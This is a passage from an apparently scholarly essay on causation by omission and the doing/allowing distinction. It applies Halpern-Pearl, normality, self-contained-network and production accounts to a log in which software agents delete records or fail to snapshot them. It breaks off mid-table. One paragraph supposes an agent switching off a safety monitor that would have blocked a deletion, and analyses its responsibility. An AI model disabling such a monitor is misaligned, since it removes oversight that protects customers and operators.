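Finally, the analyst must decide which agents were able to act. If an agent had no permission to take snapshots, the variable for its action can only be 0. The Halpern-Pearl definitions require an alternative value, so that agent's inaction cannot be a cause. But being able to act can mean more than having permission. An agent may have had permission without knowing that the records were in danger, and the equations do not determine whether that agent could have saved them.

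### None of them, or all of them?

One way to stop the list from growing is to deny that omissions ever cause anything. Dowe argues for this in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* and calls the relation between an omission and its result "quasi-causation". *Absence and Abnormality* explains that, on theories of this kind, neither my failure to water my plants nor Jeff Bezos's failure to water them causes them to wither, because neither absence transfers energy or anything similar to the plants. Likewise, nothing passed from the backup agent to the records, whereas the operations agent's command reached the storage system and changed what was there.

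Many ordinary causes work through an absence. *The Absent Relata Problem* gives the example of the guillotine, which kills by stopping oxygenated blood from reaching the brain. If absences cannot be links in a causal chain, it is hard to see how the blade causes the death. Similarly, many storage systems delete a record by removing the entry that points to it, and later searches fail because the entry is missing. A theory that rules out the backup agent as a cause because absences cannot be causal links may therefore rule out the operations agent too.

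Beebee also denies that omissions are causes, but her reason is that causation is a relation between events, and an omission is not an event. On her view, omissions can still explain outcomes. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is true and informative, although there was no event of "somebody's shooting him" beyond one particular person's shot. Similarly, "the records were lost because the backup agent took no snapshot" can be true. It means that the history of the loss included no snapshot, and that things would have gone better with one. But "the missing snapshot caused the loss" is false on this view. The explanation that mentions the email agent is just as true as the one about the backup agent, but it is useless to someone who wants to know what went wrong.

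The opposite answer is that all of these omissions are causes. David Lewis wanted a theory of causation to allow absences to be causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. The standard case is a gardener's failure to water plants. Lewis thought that we single out one cause from the many because of our interests, not because of a difference in the causal facts. On this view, the Queen's failure to water the plants is also a cause, but we don't mention it because nobody was asking about her. This answer has the advantage of treating like cases alike, and it leaves the but-for test unchanged.

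Beebee replies that most people, if asked, would deny that the Queen or the cow was a cause, rather than just leave them unmentioned. Common sense therefore conflicts both with the view that no omission is a cause, because people think the neighbour who promised was one, and with the view that all omissions are causes, because people think nobody else was.

A compromise would count an omission as a cause only if the missing act could easily have happened. The backup agent might well have taken a snapshot that night, but the email agent was never likely to. Beebee rejects this compromise, partly because any cut-off for "easily" would be arbitrary. The other objection is that it would exclude the most persistent neglect. A man who always neglects his dog is very unlikely to take it to the vet, yet we still say that his neglect caused the dog to go blind. Similarly, if a backup agent had failed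 every night for a year, its next failure would not count as a cause.

### Counting only departures from the norm

The dog's owner seems to differ from everyone else because he was supposed to act. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that we single out an omission as a cause when it is abnormal, as when someone who usually waters her neighbour's orchids stops. Jane Stapleton, as Beebee recounts, added that duties matter even without habits. If a park ranger fails to inspect a rotten tree and it crushes some rare flowers, we name the ranger's failure as a cause, even if it was the ranger's first day. Sarah McGrath turned the idea into a definition, which *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) quotes: an omission causes an outcome if both occurred and the missing act is a "normal would-be preventer" of the outcome.

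To use this idea in a causal model, we have to mark which values are normal. Hitchcock calls a variable's value its default if we would expect it without any information about intervening causes, and calls any other value deviant. A living person stays alive unless something kills them, so being alive is the default. In a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Hitchcock's rules of thumb are that temporary events and human actions that require voluntary movement tend to be deviant, and that deviant values usually need explaining, while defaults often do not.

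These guides can conflict for a software agent. Taking a snapshot is a temporary action, which suggests that S = 0 is the default. But if the agent runs on a nightly schedule, we would expect a snapshot unless something interfered, which suggests that the default is S = 1.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank whole worlds by normality instead of ranking single values. A world gives a value to every variable, and *s* ⪰ *s*′ means that *s* is at least as normal as *s*′. Normality covers both what usually happens and what laws, morals, policies and proper functioning require. Some worlds may be incomparable, with neither at least as normal as the other. Halpern's earlier version did not allow this because it gave every world a number.

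The ranking adds one requirement to the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition. To show that *X* = *x* is a cause, clause AC2(a) requires a world, called a witness, in which *X* has another value and the outcome does not occur. With the ranking, the witness must also be at least as normal as the actual world. This limits which worlds can serve as witnesses but does not change what would have happened under any intervention.

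Halpern and Hitchcock show that rival views about omissions correspond to different rankings of the worlds in the same model. The table applies their analysis to BASE, with each world written as (S, A, L). The actual world is (0, 1, 1). The witness for the deletion is (0, 0, 0), and the witness for the missing snapshot is (1, 1, 0).

| View | Ranking, most normal first | Missing snapshot |
|---|---|---|
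| Omissions are never causes | (0,0,0) ≻ (0,1,1) ≻ (1,1,0) | Not a cause |
| Omissions are lesser causes | (0,0,0) ≻ (1,1,0) ⪰ (0,1,1) | A cause, but a weaker one than the deletion |
| Omissions are full causes | (0,0,0) ≡ (1,1,0) ≻ (0,1,1) | As much a cause as the deletion |
| It depends on the norm | Varies with the agent's duties | A cause only if a snapshot was due |

Here ≻ means "more normal than" and ≡ means "equally normal". The ranking also determines the grades. One cause is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal.

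### A backup agent with and without a duty

If the backup agent had no duty to take snapshots and did not usually take them, the world with a snapshot is less normal than the actual one. That world therefore cannot serve as a witness, and the backup agent's omission is not a cause. If company policy required a snapshot every night, the world with a snapshot is more normal than the actual one, and the omission is a cause. In both cases, the email agent's not taking a snapshot is not a cause, because it would be abnormal for that agent to take one.

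The same reasoning applies to the deletion, which may itself have been forbidden or required. Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline is that one world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. This gives four cases:

| | Deletion forbidden | Deletion required |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to take a snapshot | Only the deletion is a cause | Neither is a cause |
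| Duty to take a snapshot | Both are causes | Only the missing snapshot is a cause |

When both agents broke a rule, the two witnesses are incomparable, because each corrects one breach and leaves the other. The ranking then gives no reason to call either agent the main cause, unless the company considers one rule more important.

The right-hand column is much harder to accept because, as with the method based on specifications, an agent that deletes records on instructions does not count as a cause of their loss. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper raised the more general worry that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could apparently never be a cause. They reply that judgements of actual causation are selective in this way, as when we leave out the oxygen in explaining a fire. Their reply is plausible for oxygen but less plausible for a delete command.

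### How people judge

There is good evidence that norms affect what people call a cause. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later she needs to write down a message but has no pens left. Each participant rated one statement on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 for the statement that the assistant did.

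When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's conduct was the same in both versions, so participants seem to judge each candidate cause by comparing it with the other.

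Henne and colleagues tested whether people count omissions as causes. In one story, Janet is supposed to oil a machine, but neither she nor Kate does so, and it breaks down. When Kate was Janet's designated backup, 92% of 37 participants agreed that Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown. When nobody expected Kate to do it, only 21% of 28 participants agreed. Almost everyone in both versions said Janet's omission caused the breakdown, so naming Kate's omission as a cause did not stop participants from naming Janet's. In another story, a player in an invented ball game doesn't warn a teammate about an opponent. Of the participants who read that the rules allowed a warning, 72% called the silence a cause, compared with 24% of those who read that the rules forbade it.

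Participants might have been guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, so Henne and colleagues also ran a memory test. All 136 participants read that Kate's inaction "allowed" the machine to break down, and later filled in the missing verb. 71% wrongly remembered "caused" when Kate was the backup, compared with 48% when she was not. This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from how people interpret the question. But nearly half still made the mistake when Kate had broken no norm, so the norm cannot be the whole explanation.

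Henne and colleagues also tested Beebee's suggestion that people confuse causing with explaining. If so, they reasoned, people who think more carefully should be less willing to call an omission a cause. They gave 148 students a short test of how well people resist a tempting wrong answer, and found that scores made no detectable difference. It also didn't matter whether they asked if Kate's omission "caused" the breakdown or if the machine broke down "because" of it. This is weak evidence against Beebee, as they partly concede, because it rests on finding no effect. Students could also do well on the test without distinguishing causes from explanations.

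Some kinds of norm may matter more than others. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose argue that people's causal judgements depend on rules about what people may do, not on what is typical. They conclude that theories such as Hitchcock's and Halpern and Hitchcock's fail to match ordinary judgements in some simple cases, and would do better to drop typicality. If they are right, a backup agent's written duties matter more than its habits, and a long record of missed snapshots does not excuse the agent. Halpern and Hitchcock, however, suspect that if a neighbour is known to be unreliable, people will attribute some of the causation to the homeowner who relied on that neighbour, even if the neighbour is no less to blame.

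### Should causation depend on norms?

Even if people do judge this way, they may be mistaken. Beebee objects that a company's policies cannot change what caused what. If they could, two people with different standards would disagree about the causes of the same event, and neither would be wrong. Nappo reports that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer treat the effect of norms as a bias. They note that people's judgements of probability are also biased, and nobody proposes to build those biases into the mathematics of probability.

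Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part of causation is in the equations. Whether a snapshot would have saved the records does not depend on anyone's duties. Judgements of actual causation serve the narrower purpose of assigning responsibility after the event and finding something to correct, so it makes sense for norms to influence them. A company that wants to prevent another loss should repair the backup agent and leave the email agent alone. Henne and colleagues go further and argue that the meaning of "cause" depends partly on how ordinary speakers use it, and that this use already includes norms.

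Nappo's objections are more specific. One is that people often can't say what is normal without already knowing which verdict they want. Suppose an automatic switch randomly sends trains along a mountain line or a coastal line. The coastal line is blocked, the switch happens to choose the mountain line, and the train arrives. The switch's position seems to be a cause of the arrival, but neither position is more normal than the other. The position counts as a cause if we rank the two as equally normal, but not if we call them incomparable. A backup agent with no written duties and irregular habits would raise the same difficulty. If there is a written policy, though, we can settle the ranking before asking about causes.

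Another objection is that judgements often stay the same when the norms change. Nappo imagines engineers who routinely activate a system that clears the track. On the one day when something is blocking it, their routine action still prevents an accident. The same problem arises in the deletion log. Suppose the backup agent takes its required snapshot, the operations agent then deletes the records against the rules, and the records survive. The world without a snapshot is less normal than the actual one, so it cannot be a witness, and the snapshot is not a cause of the records' survival. The definition therefore wrongly implies that neglecting the duty causes a loss but performing it never prevents one.

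Nappo also offers a counterexample, but it fails because it overlooks clause AC2(b). Suzy throws a ball to Billy, and a dog catches it just before it would have hit a hidden, transparent partition. The partition did not stop the ball, but Nappo claims the definition implies that it did, even in a model with a variable for whether the ball hits the partition. Suppose the dog does not catch the ball, the partition is up, and we restore "the ball hits the partition" to its actual value, false. The ball then reaches Billy, so AC2(b) is not satisfied and the partition is not a cause. Restoring HB to 0 likewise shows that, under the definition, the cleanup agent in PREEMPTION is not a cause.

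The required snapshot is the more serious case, and it suggests using norms only to grade causes, not to exclude them. Nappo's similar proposal is that an event is causally relevant if the outcome depends on it, and that what is normal helps us choose which relevant event to call the cause. The required snapshot then counts as a cause of the records' survival, and a deletion carried out on instructions still counts as a cause of their loss. The drawback is that the email agent's inaction is a cause again, though a very poor one, whereas most of Henne and colleagues' participants denied that Kate's inaction was a cause at all when nobody expected her to act. For an incident investigation, that drawback seems acceptable, because a graded list shows which duties put the backup agent near the top, and anyone who disputes those duties can challenge them directly.

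## How can a causal model tell doing from allowing?

In BASE, the loss of the records depends on both the deletion and the missing snapshot, so causation can't be what separates destroying the records from allowing their loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion using the example of houseplants that die because their owner never watered them. If there is a difference, it lies in how each agent is connected to the outcome.

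The difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't depend on whether the agent moved. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a patient in a coma on a respirator (Colombo, 2018, *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*). In one version, an enemy sneaks in and removes the respirator. In the other, a doctor switches it off after an ethics committee decides it should be. The patient dies either way, but Kagan holds that the enemy does harm and the doctor only allows it. Jonathan Bennett described the reverse case. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she will be able to breathe if he moves at all. He stays still and she suffocates, and it is natural to say that he killed her.

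### Sequences, actions and alternatives

Philippa Foot distinguished doing from allowing by the agent's relation to a harmful sequence of events. An agent may start the sequence, keep it going, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to stop it. She counted the first two as doing and the last two as allowing. In BASE, the operations agent starts the sequence and the backup agent fails to stop it.

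Warren Quinn asked whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. The action can be an object's rather than the agent's own. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to save some drowning swimmers, and you see a person tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you can reach the swimmers in time. Quinn thought that you kill this person, because you want the train to keep moving. If you had let it run for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die. On this view, whether an agent does harm or allows it can depend on what the agent wanted.

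Another family of tests compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. These tests can misclassify an allowing as a doing, as Kagan showed. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance, begs the king for food, is refused and starves. Had the king never existed, the younger brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so by this standard the king killed him. The tests can also misclassify a doing as an allowing. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death, but if Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. By this standard Franz merely allowed the death. One could ask instead whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently, but that would not separate doing from allowing, since anyone who watches a person drown could have reacted differently.

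On Bennett's test, an agent does harm if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided the harm, and otherwise allows it. Quinn objected with the case of Henry. If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's test Henry kills Bill by sitting still. Howard-Snyder's objection has the structure of PREEMPTION. An assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, in most cases, so on Bennett's test he only allowed the death. Bennett answered that the outcome to consider is death at that particular moment, but we can suppose that the second assassin would have fired at the same moment.

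Fiona Woollard, returning to Foot's sequences, asks whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm or only a condition for it. Positive facts, and facts contrary to what we normally take for granted, can be part of the sequence. Other facts are normally only conditions. One exception is the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim.

| Test | Operations agent, BASE | Backup agent, BASE | Operations agent, PREEMPTION |
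|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: relation to the harmful sequence | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| Quinn: most direct contribution | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| Would the loss have happened without the agent? | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Bennett: most alternatives | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Woollard: part of the sequence or a condition | Doing | Allowing | Doing |

Foot, Quinn and Woollard get all three right, but only if we already know which events led to the loss. An investigator with two delete commands and two identical acknowledgements is still trying to find that out. A causal model's equations set out the sequence of events, so they are a natural place to look for the distinction between doing and allowing.

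### Self-contained networks

Hitchcock starts from a principle about defaults: variables that all have their default values do not by themselves push another variable away from its default. If they seem to, something has been left out of the story. The definition has two parts. (A variable's parents are the variables on the right-hand side of its equation.)

- The **network** connecting *X* to *Y* consists of *X*, *Y* and every variable on a path from *X* to *Y*.
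- The network is **self-contained** if each variable in it that has parents in it takes its default value whenever all of those parents do. Parents outside the network keep their actual values.

In Hitchcock's assassin and bodyguard example, P is the poisoning, G is the giving of the antidote and D is the death, with D = P ∧ ¬G and every default 0. The network from the poisoning to the death is {P, D}. If P is 0, then D is 0, so the network is self-contained. The network from the antidote to the death is {G, D}. G is at its default, but D is 1 because the poison is in the coffee. Explaining the death therefore requires mentioning the poison, which is outside this network. Hitchcock calls this second kind of dependence parasitic and leaves open whether it is genuine causation.

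Colombo uses the difference to define doing and allowing:

- An agent **does** harm if the harm depends on its action within a self-contained network.
- An agent **allows** harm if the harm depends on its action within a network that is not self-contained.

The poisoner kills the victim, while the bodyguard lets the victim die. If the harm does not depend on the agent's action at all, the agent neither does nor allows it.

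BASE works in the same way. Take every default to be 0, so that nobody is expected to delete or to take a snapshot and the records are expected to survive. The operations agent's command affects the loss through HA, and HA also affects HB, so the network is {A, HA, HB, L}. We check each variable that has a parent in it:

1. If A = 0, then HA = 0.
2. If HA = 0, then HB = B ∧ ¬HA = 0 ∧ 1 = 0, because B is outside the network and was in fact 0.
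3. If HA = 0 and HB = 0, then L = (0 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 0.

The operations agent does the harm because its network is self-contained and the loss depends on A. The backup agent's network is {S, L}. With S at its default of 0 and HA at its actual value of 1, L = (1 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬0 = 1. The backup agent allows the harm because this network is not self-contained and the loss depends on S.

### When another deletion is waiting

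In PREEMPTION the second step fails. The cleanup agent has also issued its command, so B is 1, and if HA is 0 then HB = 1 ∧ 1 = 1. HB therefore leaves its default even though HA, its only parent in the network, is at its default. So the network is not self-contained, and, as shown earlier, the loss does not depend on A either. The operations agent thus counts as neither doing harm nor allowing it, even though its command removed the records.

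The usual remedy is to hold HB at its actual value of 0. HB then no longer responds to HA, leaving the network {A, HA, L}. If A is 0, then HA and L are also 0. The loss now depends on the command within a self-contained network, so the operations agent did it. As before, holding HB at 0 does not implicate the cleanup agent. The backup agent still allows the loss.

Hitchcock holds variables fixed only when a network is not self-contained and the outcome does not depend on the candidate cause. This resolves a problem case for the Halpern-Pearl definitions, in which a cleanup agent deletes records only when it finds a snapshot of them. If S, B and L stand for the snapshot, the deletion and the loss of the records, the equations are B = S and L = B ∧ ¬S. When S is 0, B and L are also 0, so the network is self-contained and no variables are held fixed. The records survive with or without the snapshot,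 so Hitchcock's account gives the correct verdict that the snapshot did not save them.

OVERDETERMINATION needs the looser contingencies of the original Halpern-Pearl definition, under which each deleting agent does the harm. The restriction to networks that are not self-contained is useful again here, because without it a bodyguard who puts antidote in unpoisoned coffee might count as having saved a life. But the restriction also implies that if two agents in the log each take a snapshot and the operations agent then deletes the records, neither snapshot counts as having saved them. Hitchcock acknowledges the same awkward result for two bodyguards who both give an antidote to a poisoned victim.

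### A backup agent with a duty

So far the backup agent has had no duty. Suppose company policy requires a snapshot every night, so that the default for S is 1. If S is 1, then L = (1 ∨ 0) ∧ ¬1 = 0, which is the default for L. The network {S, L} is now self-contained, and the negligent backup agent does the harm, just as the operations agent does, even though the equations and everyone's actions are the same as before.

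The example follows a general rule. A network of one step between two-valued variables, where the outcome depends on the action, is self-contained exactly when the action's default would lead to the outcome's default. Changing only one default therefore turns doing into allowing, or the reverse. Suppose instead that the operations agent's instructions require it to delete the records. Its default is then A = 1, which leads to the loss, so the network is not self-contained and the agent counts as merely allowing the loss of the records, even though it deleted them.

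Colombo notices the difficulty in the case of the neighbour who promised to water the flowers. The promise makes watering the neighbour's default. If the flowers' default is to live, a neighbour who forgets to water them counts as killing them. Colombo therefore makes dying the flowers' default, because unwatered flowers naturally die, and the neighbour then only allows their death. But this default can't then be used in the case of the Queen of England.

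| Default for the flowers | Neighbour (default: waters them) | Queen (default: does not water them) |
|---|---|---|
| They live | Does the harm | Allows it |
| They die | Allows the harm | Does it |

Using either row alone implies that somebody kills the flowers by not watering them, and with the second row that person is the Queen. Colombo therefore uses the second row for the neighbour and the first for the Queen, reasoning that we expect the flowers to live once somebody has promised to water them. The Queen still counts as allowing their death, so Colombo follows Hitchcock in treating a variable that has its default value as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. She concedes that the solution is not particularly elegant.

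Under the background rule, a one-step network cannot contain an allowing as long as the harm itself is the departure from the default. The bodyguard's not giving the antidote was also a default, and so was the missing snapshot when the backup agent had no duty. The rule therefore implies that neither the bodyguard nor the backup agent allowed anything. If a duty instead makes the safeguard the default, they did the harm. Colombo's final definition sets the rule aside, so the bodyguard again counts as allowing harm, but so does the Queen.

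For the log, changing the outcome's default means treating the loss of the records as what was going to happen anyway. The backup agent with a duty then correctly counts as merely allowing the loss. But so does the operations agent, because the records would have survived if it had held back, and their survival is now a departure from the default. To tell the two agents apart, we would have to give the records one default when judging the backup agent and another when judging the operations agent, in the same report on the same night. Also, unlike flowers, records don't disappear when everyone leaves them alone.

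A better repair might let the default depend on what has already happened. Hitchcock does this for a victim's state at two o'clock. If the victim was dead at one, the default is that he is still dead. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) suggests that death may be the default once we take it for granted that someone's food is poisoned. For the records, the rule would be that they survive by default unless a command has removed them, and are lost by default if one has and nobody intervenes. Under this single rule, the operations agent does the harm and the backup agent with a duty allows it. But a backup agent with no duty now does the harm too, because its inaction leads by default to a loss that is the default. So does the agent that answers customers' email, if it could have taken a snapshot. We would need the background rule to exclude both agents, and that rule would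 also exclude an operations agent that deleted the records on instructions.

### Switching off and taking away

Building duties into defaults clearly works in one case, Kagan's respirator. Nobody expects an enemy to switch off a respirator, so by default it stays on and the patient lives, and an enemy who switches it off kills the patient. If we think a doctor ought to follow the committee's decision to switch it off, the default is that the doctor does so. That default leads to a death, so the network is not self-contained and the doctor allows the patient to die. Someone who thinks doctors must never do this will set the default the other way and conclude that the doctor killed the patient.

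Other cases of removing a barrier divide people for a different reason. Colombo collects several:

- A client learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village, and telephones to stop it.
- A doctor connects a patient to a respirator, then disconnects him to save five others who have just arrived.
- A cart is rolling towards a rock that will stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart injures Bill.
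- A cart full of water is rolling towards Bill, who is dying of thirst. Sue puts a rock in its way.

Most people agree that the client only allows the villagers to die. The other three cases are harder. Foot counts removing a barrier as allowing, so Sue's taking away the rock would be allowing, which many will find hard to believe. For Woollard, it matters whose barrier it is and whether it works only by continuing to use the agent's own resources. Colombo thinks the answer depends on when we take the normal course of events to begin. If we start before the doctor did anything, the normal course is that the patient dies, so the doctor allows his death by disconnecting him. If we start once the respirator is running, the normal course is that he lives, so the doctor kills him.

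The same question arises when an agent switches off a safeguard. Suppose a monitor would have blocked the operations agent's command, but another agent turned it off first. Let K be the switching off and M the monitor's being on, with M = ¬K and L = A ∧ ¬M. If the monitor runs all the time, its default is 1. The path from K to L is then self-contained, because when K takes its default (no switching off), M and L take theirs (monitor on, records safe). So the agent that turned off the monitor did the harm, along with the operations agent. If the agent that turned it off had also started it a moment earlier, for some purpose of its own, we might take "off" as the default. Then M would depart from its default when K did not, and the agent would only have allowed the loss. An investigator who has to choose between these defaults could reasonably use Woollard's question about whose protection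 it was. A monitor that belongs to the customer, or that the company runs for the customer's benefit, is not one agent's to withdraw.

### Is the account circular?

An obvious objection is that whoever sets the defaults has already decided what counts as doing and what counts as allowing. Colombo grants much of this. She says her account explains our use of the distinction but is not very deep, and that one could see it as putting our intuitions into the values of the variables.

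Many people want to know whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. If an act counts as doing partly because it breaks a moral rule, the answer is yes by definition, which makes the question uninteresting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to keep morality out of the definition. It also gives counterexamples to simply equating doing with wrongdoing, since killing in self-defence can be acceptable and letting one's own children die by failing to feed them is appalling.

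Colombo disagrees about the children. She thinks that a parent who starves a baby does it harm, because the duty to feed one's child is so widely accepted that feeding is the default. But she also criticises Kagan's suggestion that doing harm amounts to bringing it about in breach of a norm. Her counterexample is a doctor who withholds adrenaline from a man in shock from a bee sting. She argues that the doctor breaks a strict professional rule but still only allows the man to die. Her own model has the same problem. If the injection is the doctor's default and survival is the man's, the network is self-contained, as it is for the starved baby. To separate the two cases, she must say that death is the normal course after a bad sting but not for a hungry infant, and it is hard to see what supports this apart from the verdicts she wants to reach about the two cases.

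She replies that such disagreements are real and that the model shows where they come from. Two people who argue about whether a doctor kills a patient by giving a lethal injection at the patient's request may agree about every causal fact. They set the default differently because they disagree about whether a doctor's first duty is to heal or to respect the patient's wishes. On this view, the question "did she do it or allow it?" need not have a correct answer beyond the answer to the dispute about duties. The distinction still matters morally because it sums up considerations that matter, though it doesn't add another.

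Colombo extends this to the effects of wording. In a well-known experiment, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. One will certainly save 200 people, and the other is a gamble with a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. People tend to prefer the certain programme when it is described as "200 will be saved", but to avoid it when it is described as "400 will die". Colombo suggests that the first wording makes everyone's death the default, so choosing the programme seems to allow 400 deaths, while the second makes everyone's survival the default, so choosing it seems to cause those deaths. This argument doesn't quite work, because turning down the certain programme means accepting the gamble. The default choice therefore doesn't guarantee the default outcome, and the second network isn't self-contained either.

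She also cites a version by Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), who added a story explaining that there was only enough medicine for 200 people. The wording then had significantly less effect. This fits her view that people disagree most when a case leaves gaps for them to fill. But the participants chose between programmes, and nobody asked them whether they were doing harm or allowing it.

The reply is a good defence of using the model to locate disagreements, but a weaker defence of the model's verdicts. If the owners of the operations agent and the backup agent each propose defaults under which the other's agent did the harm, the equations cannot settle the dispute. A duty written down before the incident can, but only by establishing whether an agent did what it was supposed to do, which the parties could have done without a causal model.

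### Production without dependence

Gallow's work suggests another way to distinguish doing from allowing. In Gallow's sense, one event produces another if an unbroken chain of variables links them and every variable in the chain has departed from its default. Production is sufficient but not necessary for causation. Gallow does not equate the two because adding or removing an inessential variable along a path can change whether one event produces another. The proposed theory of causation weakens production just enough to prevent this.

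We can try production as a test for doing, and treat dependence without production as allowing. In BASE, the operations agent's command produces the loss through a chain of departures from default values, with A, HA and L all equal to 1. The loss also depends on the backup agent's inaction, but no such chain starts there because inaction is that agent's default, so it counts as allowing. PREEMPTION needs no special handling, because production concerns what actually happened. The chain from A is complete, while the chain from B breaks at HB, which is 0. In OVERDETERMINATION, both commands produce the loss, although it depends on neither of them alone.

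Production also relies on defaults, and Gallow shows that we need them. Two of Gallow's stories fit the same equations with the same values. In one, donors have bought the votes of two politicians, and the second will vote yes only if the first does not. The first votes yes and the proposal passes. In the other, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps out of the way.

| | Votes | Boulder |
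|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Donors have paid the first politician | The boulder falls |
| D = C = 1 | The first politician votes yes | The hiker jumps clear |
| A = 1 | Donors have paid the second politician | Nothing else threatens the hiker |
| B = A ∧ ¬C = 0 | The second politician does not vote yes | It is false that there is no threat |
| E = B ∨ D = 1 | The proposal passes | The hiker survives |

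The payment to the first politician caused the proposal to pass, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. No rule based only on the equations and the values can give both answers. Passing the proposal is a departure from the default and staying alive is not, so only the first story contains an unbroken chain of departures.

If duties help determine defaults, production has the same problem as self-contained networks. Failing to take a required snapshot is then a departure from the default, as is the loss of the records, so the negligent backup agent counts as having produced the loss. Gallow's examples avoid this because they are mostly networks of idealised neurons, whose default is not to fire. For software, one could similarly define a component's default as only the state it stays in if nothing acts on it. Issuing a delete command would then be a departure whether or not someone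 ordered it, and not taking a snapshot would never be one. The operations agent would do the harm and the backup agent would allow it, whether or not either had a duty. The company would consider duties afterwards, when judging how serious each agent's part was.

The drawback is that the enemy and the doctor in Kagan's respirator case now both count as doing harm. That seems acceptable, because one can say that the doctor ended the patient's life and was right to. Unlike the circular version, this one also leaves open whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

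### A theft and a mercy killing

Two cases from Richens and colleagues, whose measure of harm compares an action with a stated default, test the limits of even this approach. In the first, Bob has two dollars. Alice, a thief, sees that Eve, a more skilful thief, is about to take both, so she steals one first. Bob raises the alarm and Eve gives up. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but can see Bob, and she shoots him, so that he dies without pain.

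One causal model fits both the robbery and the shooting. Alice acts because Eve is there, and Alice's success prevents Eve's. Bob's outcome is 2 if neither woman gets to him, 1 if Alice does and 0 if only Eve does. In both cases, the default action is for Alice to do nothing. Yet Alice seems to have harmed Bob by robbing him, while Richens and colleagues follow an earlier argument that she did not harm him by shooting him.

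They get these answers by measuring harm in two ways:

| | What Eve does if Alice holds back | Bob's outcome then | Bob's actual outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Still nothing, because we hold her inaction fixed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total harm | She attacks him | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows apply to both stories. Richens and colleagues choose direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent what Eve would otherwise have done. No variable in the model represents that purpose. They don't regard this as a defect. They think the question "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous, and that shooting him was harmful in itself even though it left him better off than he would otherwise have been.

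These verdicts concern harm and don't show that Alice did something in one story and allowed something in the other. In both she plainly acted on Bob, by stealing from him in one and shooting him in the other. Both acts count as doing under production, but as merely allowing under Colombo's definition. Bob's outcome depends on Alice's act, since without it he would have ended with 0 instead of 1. But if Alice holds back, Eve attacks, so a variable on the path leaves its default while its parent in the network stays at its own. The network is therefore not self-contained, which is why the definition classifies Alice's act as allowing. Hitchcock's remedy of holding Eve's inaction fixed would correct this, but it is meant for cases where the outcome does not depend on the act, and here it does.

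An operations agent could be in Alice's position. Suppose it deletes half the records at step 1, which locks the storage system and stops the cleanup agent from deleting all of them at step 2. It may have done this to save the other half, or it may have been clearing space without knowing about the cleanup agent. Either way, the agent destroyed half the records, and the trace and the equations for the storage system would be the same. Whether it also deserves credit for saving the other half depends on why it acted.

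## Does "making happen" versus "letting happen" draw the same line?

The account based on self-contained networks distinguishes doing from allowing by the route from action to outcome. A second formal tradition leaves out the route and uses only the choices open to each agent. It grew out of stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), developed by philosophers such as Nuel Belnap and John Horty. In the deliberative version of stit logic, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees the result whatever everyone else does, and the result, unlike a sunrise, was not inevitable.

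In 2014 Lorini, Longin and Mayor used this idea to distinguish two kinds of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its choice forces the outcome. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did. De Giacomo and colleagues describe active responsibility as making something happen and passive responsibility as merely letting it happen. These definitions classify cases differently from the distinction between doing and allowing, even though the same phrases would describe that distinction equally well.

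### Strategies and a plant

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, by De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, states the definitions for finite traces. It divides the atoms between one agent and its environment, which includes everything the agent does not control. A strategy is a rule that gives one side's next move for every sequence of moves the other side may have made. An agent strategy σ and an environment strategy ε together produce one trace, Play(σ, ε). A temporal formula E limits which environment strategies are possible.

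- An agent using σ is actively responsible for φ if Play(σ, ε) satisfies φ for every ε that E allows, and some other pair of strategies, with the environment still obeying E, would avoid φ.
- An agent using σ against ε is passively responsible for φ if Play(σ, ε) satisfies φ, and for some other agent strategy σ′, Play(σ′, ε) does not.

In their example, a robot looks after a plant. It can water the plant in the morning, in the evening, at both times or never, and rain may also water the plant.

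| Robot | Weather | Outcome | Robot's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
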